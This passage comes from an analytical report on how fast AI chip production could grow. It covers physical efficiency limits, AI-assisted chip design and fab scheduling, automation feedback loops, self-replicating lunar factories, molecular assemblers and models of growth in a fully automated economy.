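But a circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed needs ten times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time. That makes reversible chips a poor use of wafers while wafers are scarce. They would make more sense if wafers were plentiful and electricity or cooling were in short supply.

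Reversible computing is at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a small chip that recovers part of the energy from simple circuits, but no company yet sells a reversible AI accelerator. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that the technology is unlikely to be worthwhile on Earth, because the designs are more complicated, errors are harder to correct, and no real circuit is perfectly reversible. It suggests that reversible computing could be more useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of.

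Even a perfectly reversible computer would have a maximum speed. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a theorem of quantum mechanics. A system with energy *E* can change from one state to a fully distinct one at most 2*E*/π*ħ* times a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter has an energy of *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is

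**2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second**

That is about 10³⁵ times the speed of a B200, although Lloyd's operations are simpler. Reaching it would mean using all the energy in the matter for computing, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build such a computer. The bound does not rule out the vast computers early singularity writers hoped for, but it doesn't help forecast progress in chips.

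### Which limit comes first?

At the recent pace, all these ceilings on efficiency are far away:

| Ceiling | Remaining improvement | Time to reach it at 30% to 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current kind of transistor | 200 times | 16 to 20 years |
| Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation | 3 million times | 44 to 57 years |

There is also a lot of room to make more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips could use about 300,000 times as much energy as they did at the time of the estimate, if AI's share of electricity rose 100-fold and solar power on Earth raised the total supply 3,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's output would allow another billionfold increase. The estimate assumed that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. By late 2025 AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, closer to 1%, so a small part of the 300,000-fold increase has already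 happened. At 15% growth a year, roughly what 120 new EUV machines a year would allow after 2030, a 300,000-fold increase would take 90 years.

Limits on how fast chips can improve therefore matter decades before physical limits do. However, some sources of improvement have low limits of their own. Shorter number formats can add little more, and if specialization also slows, gains per chip could fall from 60% a year toward 36% within a few years.

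If much faster research made chips improve ten times as quickly on a logarithmic scale, they would use up the 200-fold improvement in about two years. But Davidson and colleagues point out in their paper on intelligence explosions that even fully automated chip research would face delays. Fabs need months to adopt a new technology, then many more months to make enough of the new chips to matter.

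## How far can automation and AI speed up chipmaking?

Machines already do most of the routine work inside an advanced fab, so replacing the remaining operators would add few wafers. AI could save much more time by speeding up chip design, finding faults faster and shortening queues. The longest delays come from building new fabs and their machines, which still depends heavily on skilled people.

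### Who does what in a fab

Wafers travel in lots of 25 inside sealed plastic pods, which small vehicles on ceiling rails carry from machine to machine. Scheduling software picks the next lot for each machine and a robot arm unloads the wafers, so people rarely touch them.

Software also keeps the process on target. After a step such as etching, another machine measures a few wafers, and a controller uses the result to adjust the settings for the next lot. A simple version follows the rule

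**new correction = old correction + λ × latest error**

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an etching machine starts leaving every line 1 nm too wide, and λ is 0.3. The error falls to 0.7 nm after one correction, 0.49 nm after two and less than 0.1 nm after seven. A larger λ would fix the problem sooner, but it would also make the controller overreact to random measurement errors.

People still clean and repair chipmaking machines, trace the causes of unexpected defects and develop new processes. They also build the fabs, assemble the machines at companies such as ASML and install them.

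Lower wages for fab workers would hardly change output, because the bottleneck machines already run day and night. Wages are also a small part of the cost. A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month and employs 3,000 people at $100,000 a year each would spend about $800 per wafer on wages, compared with roughly $11,000 on the building and equipment.

Running fabs better could increase output from the same machines, but only by a limited amount. Eliminating the 15% idle time that planners allow would raise output by 18%. Raising uptime from 90% to 100% would add 11%, and ending rework on 3% of layers would add 3%. Eliminating defects would add 28% for large AI dies whose makers already switch off faulty units. Together, these gains would multiply output by about 1.7, the same increase that growth of 2.5 times a year produces in seven months. No real fab could achieve all four, though better resists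 or faster machines could raise output further.

More workers would help most where a shortage of them delays expansion. TSMC's C. C. Wei said in June that talent was the company's biggest shortage, according to The Star's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Robots that could fit out cleanrooms would let TSMC build more fabs at once. Robots with the skills of Zeiss's mirror makers could help ASML increase its output, but that craft is much harder to automate.

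### AI in chip design

Designers first decide what a chip should do and describe its logic. Then, in physical implementation, they arrange billions of transistors and the wires between them so that the chip is fast enough, doesn't overheat and obeys the fab's design rules.

In November 2026, TSMC presented an AI Design Kit that gives AI agents its knowledge of this second stage. The agents work around the clock, changing settings in ordinary design software, checking the result and trying again. TSMC claims that the kit raises productivity three to five times in digital design and 1.5 times in fixing rule violations, according to Mynavi News' *半導体設計をAIエージェントが自律化、TSMCが「AI Design Kit」で目指す生産性向上* (2026). For analog circuits, it claims a gain of up to six times, but earlier automation had already raised productivity about three times, so the agents account for only the last doubling.

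Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026) reports that some customers want to cut a design cycle from 18 months to 12. TSMC's AI Design Kit alone probably can't save that much. If physical implementation takes 6 of the 18 months, making it five times as fast saves less than 5 months. Harder designs will also offset part of the gain, since TSMC's coming A14 process has 3.6 times as many design rules as its 5 nm generation.

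These are the seller's figures. TSMC has published no independent tests of how much design time the kit saves, according to Kiến Thức's *TSMC đưa AI agent vào quy trình thiết kế chip*, an article on a Vietnamese news site. Engineers still choose the architecture and check that the chip works. The design-software companies offer little more evidence. Cadence claims that its tools for custom circuits reduce design iterations by up to 2.5 times, and Synopsys describes new AI agents without giving a measured effect.

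An earlier case shows why independent tests matter. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their AI program could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the program's layouts in its TPU chips. But when Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023, older optimization programs and a commercial tool often did as well or better. Google objected that the testers had skipped the program's pre-training and used too little computing power. The program can clearly produce usable layouts, but the size of its advantage over other tools is uncertain.

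### AI in manufacturing

Lithography takes a lot of computing before a fab prints anything. Light spreads as it passes the fine shapes on a mask, so engineers must calculate a distorted mask that will print the right pattern. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its cuLitho software could cut the calculation for a single mask from two weeks to one night. In tests with TSMC, the software ran 40 to 60 times as fast as the usual method. Most of that gain comes from using GPUs instead of ordinary processors, and Nvidia credits generative AI with only a further doubling. Making the mask and printing the wafers still take as long as before.

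Fabs also use AI to sort microscope images of defects and to find the machine that a group of faulty wafers all passed through. This can raise yield, but fabs rarely publish their yields, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

Most published evidence on scheduling comes from simulated fabs. Pierre Tassel and colleagues, including engineers from the chipmaker Infineon, reported in 2023 that orders finished sooner under a trained scheduler than under standard rules. Whether the gain carries over to a real fab depends on how well the simulation models breakdowns and other surprises.

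In September 2026, Cliff Hou said TSMC was using AI to optimize and accelerate production, according to Xataka, but the report includes no figure for the improvement. In November he recommended AI to make up for Taiwan's shrinking workforce. He also warned companies not to give AI agents system permissions, 聯合新聞網 reported. A company that follows this advice will keep people involved in some decisions even after software can make them, because one bad setting in a fab can ruin many wafers.

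### Three feedback loops

Aveek Sarkar, who manages TSMC's work with design partners, described a feedback loop in which faster chips lead to better AI models, better models lead to better chip design tools, and those tools lead to faster chips, according to HeadTopics' *TSMC Open Innovation Platform (OIP)* (2026). He expects human experience to remain necessary.

Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI took over all the work. They distinguish three loops:

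| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for later adjustments |
| Chip technology | Does all the research and design thinking at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make enough chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots, including mining the materials | Years to build new fabs |

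A new chip design can begin production within weeks, but a few chips add little to the world's computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling about that often. Epoch AI's more recent growth rate gives about nine months. A single AI developer could increase its own computing power faster by buying a larger share of the new chips.

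They expect the software loop to start first. AI companies can watch their own researchers at work, generate the training data they need and test the results on computers. The companies also have a strong reason to automate this work first, because the delays are short.

Chip technology is harder to automate because the tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another inside companies that don't develop AI. Any new process that an AI system proposes must also be tested in a physical experiment. Chip production is expected to be automated last because it involves physical work across the whole supply chain, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

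Davidson and colleagues' order applies to full automation, when human work no longer holds a loop back. Partial automation need not follow that order. Companies are already using AI in chip design while people still do most AI research, and robots have carried wafers for decades.

A fully automated loop speeds up over time if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Davidson and colleagues put the probability of this at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They call these numbers very rough. Chip production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. But it has the longest delay, so it could start slowly even if it eventually became very fast.

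They also expect AI to shorten the delays, and argue that the slowest kinds of research, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of progress. They suggest that the theoretical limit might be for chip production to double in days, since a population of fruit flies, brains included, can do so. But fruit flies are weak evidence about chip fabs, which use completely different materials and methods.

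### From a design to installed chips

Hot lots, which are batches of wafers that jump every queue in a fab, give an idea of how much chipmaking could speed up. They commonly finish in about half the normal time, so if a wafer normally takes 13 weeks, a hot lot takes six or seven. The machines and process steps are the same, so the difference is almost entirely waiting time.

Even in a hot lot, wafers spend much of their time waiting for each other. An EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour takes 20 minutes to process a lot of 25, although each wafer needs only 48 seconds. Over 20 EUV passes, the lot spends 6 hours 40 minutes at the machines, while each wafer is under the light for at most 16 minutes. If a fab could process wafers individually and the average step took five minutes, 1,400 steps would take about five days. But the fab would have to make 25 times as many deliveries, and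 some furnace steps take hours even for one wafer.

A fab can't give every lot priority, because one lot can only jump ahead if others wait. To speed up all of them, it needs a lighter load or steadier flow. In the earlier example of ten machines with one queue, lots take 2.7 times the bare processing time at 95% load and 1.2 times at 80%. The lighter load cuts the time by more than half, but it also reduces output by 16%. AI that predicts breakdowns and smooths the flow of lots could achieve some of the same speedup without reducing output.

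The following table gives rough estimates for a chip made in an existing fab. The present times for masks and installation are assumptions.

| Stage | Time now | Main source of delay | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 months | Thinking, including simulation | 6 months |
| Making masks | 3 weeks | Physical processing | 2 weeks |
| Processing wafers | 13 weeks | Queueing | 6 weeks |
| Testing and cutting wafers | 2 weeks | Queueing | 1 week |
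| Packaging and final testing | 8 weeks | Queueing and physical processing | 4 weeks |
| Delivery and installation | 8 weeks | Physical work | 4 weeks |

The most optimistic future design time that HeadTopics mentions, six months, would shorten the whole path from about 26 months to 10. If AI made design almost instant, the rest of the path would still take 17 weeks. That is close to the three-month physical delay in one example of Yudkowsky's runaway, but a new design doesn't necessarily double computing power. Once designers have used up the gains available on one process node, another design in 17 weeks brings little improvement.

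Cutting the time between finished design and delivery from 34 weeks to 17 would deliver chips earlier without raising a fab's monthly output. If output is growing 2.5 times a year, getting chips 17 weeks earlier makes the installed total about 35% larger on any given date. After that one-time gain, growth continues at the same rate.

### Building fabs faster

TSMC has made an unusual effort to add the capacity needed to produce more wafers. According to Taipei Times (2026), Hou said on 2 September that the company was expanding five times as fast as before and building 25 fabs and packaging plants worldwide, compared with five or six a year in the past. Other reports of his remarks give smaller totals. 聯合新聞網's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上* shows that he was comparing the number of projects under way at the same time, so the fivefold increase does not make any single fab open sooner.

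Builders are in short supply, and Hou pointed out that equipment makers can't suddenly double their output. AI can help plan deliveries and check pipes and wiring against the design, but people or machines still have to install them.

Much of the delay isn't physically necessary, since TSMC's first Arizona fab took over a year longer than a similar one in Tainan. In packaging, SemiWiki reports that TSMC has cut the time from development to volume production by 30% for CoWoS and by 75% for SoIC, its method of stacking dies. TSMC worked with suppliers and testing companies on these improvements, so the figures don't measure AI's contribution.

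A plausible target for a new fab might be two and a half years, compared with three to five now: one year for construction, six months for installing and qualifying machines, and one year for the ramp. Capable robots might shorten construction further, but the finished fab can't make chips if ASML has no machine to deliver. The production loop therefore has to speed up the whole chain of toolmakers and their suppliers, including the machines that make parts for other machines.

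### When experiments set the pace

Process engineers may object that they already have plenty of ideas but lack the time to test them. If a complete test takes 13 weeks in the fab and engineers need two more weeks to interpret the results, an AI that interprets the results instantly shortens the cycle only from 15 weeks to 13. Some tests also take a fixed time. To find out how chips age, engineers commonly run them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and this test is already accelerated to simulate years of use.

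The objection is weaker if AI can reduce the number of experiments. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik and colleagues, 2023), engineers at the toolmaker Lam Research tested this with a simulated etching process. Human players and algorithms chose machine settings and paid $1,000 for each test, plus a fee for each batch. The best engineer met the target for $105,000. Algorithms working alone did better in fewer than 5% of attempts, because they wasted many tests before they found promising settings. When the engineer began the search and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by about half.

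The algorithms started with no information about plasma or etching. An AI model trained in the physics might do better, but a real process has far more steps than the simulation, and they affect each other. Engineers can test some changes in parallel by using different settings for wafers in the same lot, or run only the few steps relevant to a question. Better simulations would let them rule out more bad ideas before using any wafers.

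Faster access to physical tests also helps. TSMC plans a site in Kaohsiung with small cleanrooms and laboratories for testing new materials and equipment. Taipei Times reports that the company expects the site to make validation 25% to 50% more efficient.

If hot lots halve the time per test and AI halves the number of tests in sequence, process development could go up to four times as fast. Aging tests would reduce that gain, and so would competition for machines, since every experimental hot lot delays wafers that the fab could sell. A doubling seems more realistic with present methods. The speed of chips at fixed precision has grown 36% a year. If each year brought two years' worth of that progress, speed would grow 85% a year until the remaining improvements became harder to find.

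## Could a self-replicating factory make its own chips?

Chipmakers have to wait for toolmakers, who have to wait for their own suppliers. A factory that made all its own parts, including chips, would avoid these delays. Such a factory is mathematically possible, but nobody has built one. Most designs either rely on imported chips or use much cruder electronics.

### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann studied whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Sipper explains in *Artificial Self-Replication* that von Neumann wanted to find the logic of replication, not to build a working device. One objection was that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end.

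Von Neumann's replicator has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. Living cells similarly use their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide.

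Von Neumann proved that self-replication works on an imaginary grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbors. He described a physical machine only informally. It floats among spare parts, picks them up one at a time, checks each against its instructions and joins the right ones.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that the physical version is supplied with ready-made, fairly complex parts. If the parts are complex enough, replication becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. The proof shows that a machine can assemble a copy of itself from suitable parts, but not that any machine can make those parts from rock.

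### A factory for the Moon

A team at a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980 designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil and turn it into more machinery. After a year of setting up, it would make its own mass in new equipment every year. Ten doublings would produce about a thousand times as much equipment.

The 100 tons and the one year were starting assumptions. Robert Freitas, who developed this design, later explained in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), written with Ralph Merkle, that 100 tons was roughly what NASA could expect to land and that some of the equipment would not work well at a smaller scale. The team's mass estimates for the parts of the factory added up to between 63 and 146 tons.

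To replicate without help, a factory needs closure of matter, energy and information. It has to produce all its own materials and parts, supply enough power to build a copy, and control the whole process.

Energy was the easiest requirement to meet. The seed factory would need 1.7 megawatts, which a roof of solar cells could supply. Over a year, that is about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery, many times the energy needed to smelt common metals.

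Materials were harder because lunar soil contains only traces of many elements. A factory using all 84 elements that US industry uses would have to process nearly 3,000 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The team reduced the list to 18 elements, which cut the soil needed to 45 kg. If the factory could import the rarest tenth of its materials, it would need only 2 to 14 kg.

Making all the parts is harder still, because each new part may require another machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires on average *m* new kinds to make it. The total is

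**1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + ...) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*)**

The list ends at 2,000 kinds of part if *m* is 0.5, and at 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The factory also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough. A rigorous proof of closure would need a list of every part, down to the screws and springs, and a way to make each one. The team offered its numbers only as crude estimates.

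The plan for the lunar factory did not require information closure, since people on Earth could run the factory by remote control. Freitas and Merkle argue that full information closure is possible because computer viruses copy themselves without human help. This is weak evidence, because a virus only has to copy a file, while a lunar factory would have to diagnose faults such as a cracked furnace.

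The design included a chip plant with an estimated mass of 7 tons and a power draw of 20 kilowatts. It would have made chips like those of 1980. The team estimated that the seed's computers needed 272 billion bits of memory. A copy would need about 4 million of that era's 64-kilobit memory chips, so the plant would have to make one every eight seconds for a year. Fewer than 20 modern memory dies hold as much, but a modern memory fab weighs far more than the whole seed.

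### The effect of importing 4%

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found ways to make 90% to 96% of the mass on site. The 1980s plan of the Space Studies Institute, a research group that promoted settlements in space, assumed 90%, according to *Space Solar Power Review*. Engineers call the remaining items "vitamin parts", after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but can't make.

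If the factories double in number every year, and each copy has a mass *M* of which a share *s* comes from Earth, then

**imports in year *n* = *s* × *M* × 2ⁿ⁻¹**

The table applies this to a 100-ton seed.

| Year | Factories at year's end | Imports that year if *s* is 4% | Imports that year if *s* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 tons | 0.1 tons |
| 5 | 32 | 64 tons | 1.6 tons |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 tons | 51 tons |
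| 15 | 32,768 | 65,536 tons | 1,638 tons |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.1 million tons | 52,000 tons |

With *s* at 4%, the factory would import about 16,400 tons in its first 12 years. That is slightly more than the total payload rockets launched between 1990 and 2010, which *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) puts at 16,200 tons. At the paper's figure of $1,400 per kilogram, launching the imports for year 20 just as far as low Earth orbit would cost $2.9 trillion.

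Cutting the imported share from 4% to 0.1% reduces imports 40-fold, but they grow back to their earlier level after a little over five more doublings. If Earth can send only a fixed amount each year, growth stops being exponential. With 1,000 tons a year, the lunar industry could add only 250 factories a year, however many it already had.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Chip-making machines are enormously heavy compared with the chips they make. An EUV machine weighs roughly 180 tons, more than NASA's entire seed. At Patel's working speed, it can support about 30,000 finished 3 nm wafers a year, which together weigh less than 4 tons. The machine would need nearly 50 years to process its own weight in wafers. By Shubov's figures, a machine that makes steel pipe produces its own weight in two days, and one that makes nuts takes 10 to 26 days.

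A replicating factory needs only a small quantity of chips, so the low output would not by itself be a problem. One EUV machine can support 10 kg of wafers a day, enough for a great many robots. But the factory must have the whole machine before it can make its first chip this way. It also needs dozens of other types of machine, very pure chemicals, masks, and the equipment to make all of these. In the series above, a chip plant sharply increases *m*.

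Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who similarly noted that making a few ounces of microchips takes tons of equipment. He concluded that chips should be the first thing to import, at least early on. A designer can also choose a simpler chip plant, as the NASA team did, but each factory then needs more chips, space and power to do the same computing.

### Designs that import their chips

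RepRap, the best-known working partial replicator, is a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one of the printers made the parts for a working copy. The early models printed about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Users bought the motors, metal rods and electronics and assembled the printer by hand. This works well on Earth, where the missing parts are cheap. The share of parts a machine makes also depends heavily on how one counts, since half of the parts by number can include none of the difficult ones.

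Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein apply the same idea to spacecraft in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020). They favor small probes because a smaller probe needs less equipment to copy itself. In their design, the chips come from Earth, which limits the total number of copies as well as their growth rate. If a probe leaves with chips for 20 copies, it and all its descendants can make only 20 in total. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) takes a similar approach on a larger scale. Its robots build frames from asteroid material and fit them with electronics and actuators brought along.

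Astronauts would run Shubov's "guided" factory on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, while operators on Earth would control one on the Moon. The factory would make metal, plastic and simple machines on site, and get its most complicated machinery from Earth. Shubov thinks even solar cells might be too difficult for a lunar base to make at first. He says that about 50 doublings would turn the factory into a civilization with a power supply of 3 × 10²⁴ watts, though the stages he describes add up to 55 to 63. By then the colonies would have to make nearly everything themselves, and he doesn't explain how they would learn to make chips. He thinks people may not be able to build a fully independent factory until they have settled the solar system.

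Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, have a plan to stop importing. Their first set of lunar equipment weighs 7.7 tons, of which electronics account for about 5%. Each generation of machines makes a larger share of the electronics for the next:

| Generation | What it makes | What comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|
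| 1 | Crude metals, ceramics, gases and solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | Simple machines, later some plastics and crude components | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards and simple components | Chips |
| 4 | Large equipment, including lithography machines | Chips |
| 5 | Basic chips | About 1% of electronics |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing |

Launching 41 tons over the whole period would eventually produce 40,000 tons of equipment and up to 100,000 robots. With slower manufacturing, 12 tons would be enough for 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. If the industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips it imported would grow exponentially, as in the example above. Metzger and colleagues therefore treat local chipmaking as essential.

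The results depend on how fast the printers work. The main case assumes 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial machines printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At the commercial speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years instead of two. Casting many of the parts in molds would be faster, so this problem looks solvable.

The step from circuit boards to chips is much harder to believe. The model measures progress mainly in kilograms of parts, which doesn't show whether a lunar workshop could polish a lens or purify a chemical well enough. The plan includes dust-free laboratories, and its first chips would be cruder than Earth's. But it assumes that robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, where the work is already difficult.

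### The cost of cruder electronics

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, would rather design a self-replicating factory that doesn't need chips. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he argues that such a factory needs nearly 100% closure, meaning that it must make nearly everything it needs, including every tool that makes its parts. He proposes to 3D-print electric motors and electronic circuits from lunar materials. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* presents these motors and circuits as the basis of a general-purpose factory that could copy itself.

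In place of transistors, Ellery suggests vacuum tubes, which control a current of electrons between pieces of metal in an empty glass or ceramic container. They need only a few materials and no cleanroom. They are also big, slow and wasteful, because each one has to keep a piece of metal hot. Early computers give a rough idea of the cost:

| Machine | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Compared with B200 |
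|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, vacuum tubes, 1945 | 5,000 | 150 kW | 30 joules | about 10¹⁴ times |
| Intel 4004, early microchip, 1971 | about 90,000 | about 1 W | 10⁻⁵ joules | about 50 million times |
| Nvidia B200, 2024 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,200 W | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 1 |

The operations differ (ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, for example), but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters. Matching one B200 would take a trillion ENIACs, which would draw about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, close to the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

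Modern tubes could be much better than ENIAC's. Ellery also wants to use analog circuits, in which a voltage stands for a number, so that a few components can do the work of hundreds of digital switches. These might be good enough to steer a digger or keep a furnace at the right temperature, but they would be of little use for a factory meant to produce computing power. Such a factory could double many times and still have less computing power than one modern server.

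### Molecular manufacturing

K. Eric Drexler proposed to avoid the fab altogether. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost any stable structure by guiding chemical reactions. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) works out how this might be done with diamond-like materials in a vacuum:

1. A tool picks up a small reactive piece of a molecule, such as a pair of carbon atoms.
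2. An arm or conveyor presses the piece against a chosen spot on the object under construction.
3. The piece bonds more strongly to the object than to the tool, so it stays behind when the tool pulls away.
4. The tool picks up another piece, and larger machines join the finished blocks together.

A factory like this would need no masks, light sources or polished mirrors, and could make its own computers the same way it makes everything else. It could also be very fast. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Starting from one assembler, 36 doublings in ten hours would produce more than 68 billion. The factory in *Nanosystems* is slower, making roughly its own mass in an hour.

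Freitas and Merkle mention a shorter time, 4 seconds, for one of Drexler's designs for a robot arm. The arm has about 4 million atoms and would place a million a second, so it could place as many atoms as it contains in that time. This is not a replication time, because the arm also needs tools, raw materials, power and a controller. Heat would also be a problem. If building a kilogram of machinery released 10 megajoules, a system that doubled every 4 seconds would have to get rid of 2.5 megawatts of heat per kilogram, whereas a car engine delivers about one kilowatt per kilogram.

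Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 20 million years to make an ounce of material, so the idea depends on assemblers that copy themselves. Smalley objected that an assembler would have to control every atom near a reaction, perhaps a dozen at once, and that there is no room for that many "fingers". He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

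Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers. In them, one tool holds one reactive molecule, and ordinary chemical forces control the nearby atoms once the molecule is in the right place. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order. Cells are good evidence that small replicators are possible, since some bacteria can copy themselves in 20 minutes.

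In an exchange of letters with Drexler published in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes generally need water, and that no living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's assembler did not use enzymes, Smalley argued, Drexler had to say what chemistry it did use. Drexler answered that machines can bring molecules together in a vacuum without enzymes, as he had described in *Nanosystems*.

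Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was criticizing a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry is harder to answer. Calculations suggest that some individual reactions would work, but a factory needs a full set of reactions that work millions of times with very few errors. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

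Experiments have demonstrated some of the steps separately. IBM researchers moved single xenon atoms across a surface in 1989. In 2003, a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney made a transistor from one precisely placed phosphorus atom in 2012. These experiments support Drexler's claim that machines can position atoms, but each used a room-sized laboratory to place a few atoms.

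Work with molecules in liquid has come closer to automatic building. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order. It takes hours to add each one, whereas a ribosome adds several a second. In 2017, researchers at New York University made small rafts of DNA that doubled in number with each cycle of heating and light. The researchers supplied ready-made tiles for the rafts, much as von Neumann's machine is supplied with spare parts. By 2026 nobody had shown an assembler that could make a copy of itself from simple chemicals.

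### The smallest system known to work

Friedman offered a simple proof that full closure is possible. The factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories, since factories made the ones that exist now. People run them, but Freitas and Merkle still count this as self-replication, because closure of matter doesn't depend on who controls the process.

A single company can't do nearly as much. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. It made nearly all the parts of a car, but to count as a replicator it would have had to make the parts of a car factory.

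Even the United States doesn't have all the industries needed to make advanced chips. TSMC's fabs in Arizona use EUV machines from the Netherlands with mirrors from Germany, and most HBM comes from South Korea. Patel expects even China, which has the world's largest manufacturing industry, to make few EUV machines by 2030. The smallest system known to reproduce advanced chips therefore includes the main industries of several rich countries, which make up a large part of the world economy.

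A much smaller system may still be possible. Existing industry makes many things that a chip factory doesn't need, and often has many suppliers for the same part. Companies choose materials and machines to lower their costs, and have no reason to limit the number of different parts. The NASA team cut its list of elements from 84 to 18, and a similar effort might greatly shorten the list of machines, especially if the designers accepted older kinds of chip. Nobody has done this for a modern fab, so the minimum size is unknown.

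On Earth, a factory that copies itself can buy whatever it can't make. Robots could therefore keep building more robots without making every part themselves, but once they needed most of the world's chips, their numbers could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

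## How fast could a fully automated economy grow, and would chips hold it back?

A fully automated economy would contain its own chip industry, so its growth would depend on how fast all its industries together could reproduce their machines, buildings and power plants. Recent estimates that assume today's technology come to about one doubling a year, compared with about one every 15 years in the present economy.

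### Factories that make workers

Robin Hanson doubted that better computers alone could make growth explode, but he thinks machine workers could. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. But more machines are of little use without more people to run them, and the number of workers grows slowly, so growth today has to come mainly from innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, the slow growth in workers would no longer limit the economy.

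Economists call the resulting economy an AK model, after its equation:

***Y* = *AK***

*Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital (including robots) and *A* is the output from each unit of capital. If people reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

***g* = *sA* − *δ***

With *A* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.05, an economy that reinvests 20% of its output grows by 5% a year, and one that reinvests 80% grows by 35%. In an ordinary economy, *A* falls as the number of machines per worker rises, so heavy investment soon stops raising the growth rate. *A* stays constant when capital includes the workers.

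Hanson thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so. He also notes that the economy's doubling time fell from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand years among farmers and 15 years under industry. A similar jump would bring it to a month or less. So few jumps are weak evidence, but the argument about factories doesn't depend on them.

### Robots that build robot factories

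In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up before robots can do all physical work. AI would first direct human workers, monitoring them through cameras and microphones and advising them in real time. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. If AI guidance closed both gaps, and people who lost desk jobs doubled the manual workforce, output would rise 12-fold (2 × 3 × 2), which they round to 10.

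That looks too high. Most of the world's workers already do manual work, so their number can't easily double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile is only about 50% more productive than the average one. He estimated that AI could close about a third of that gap.

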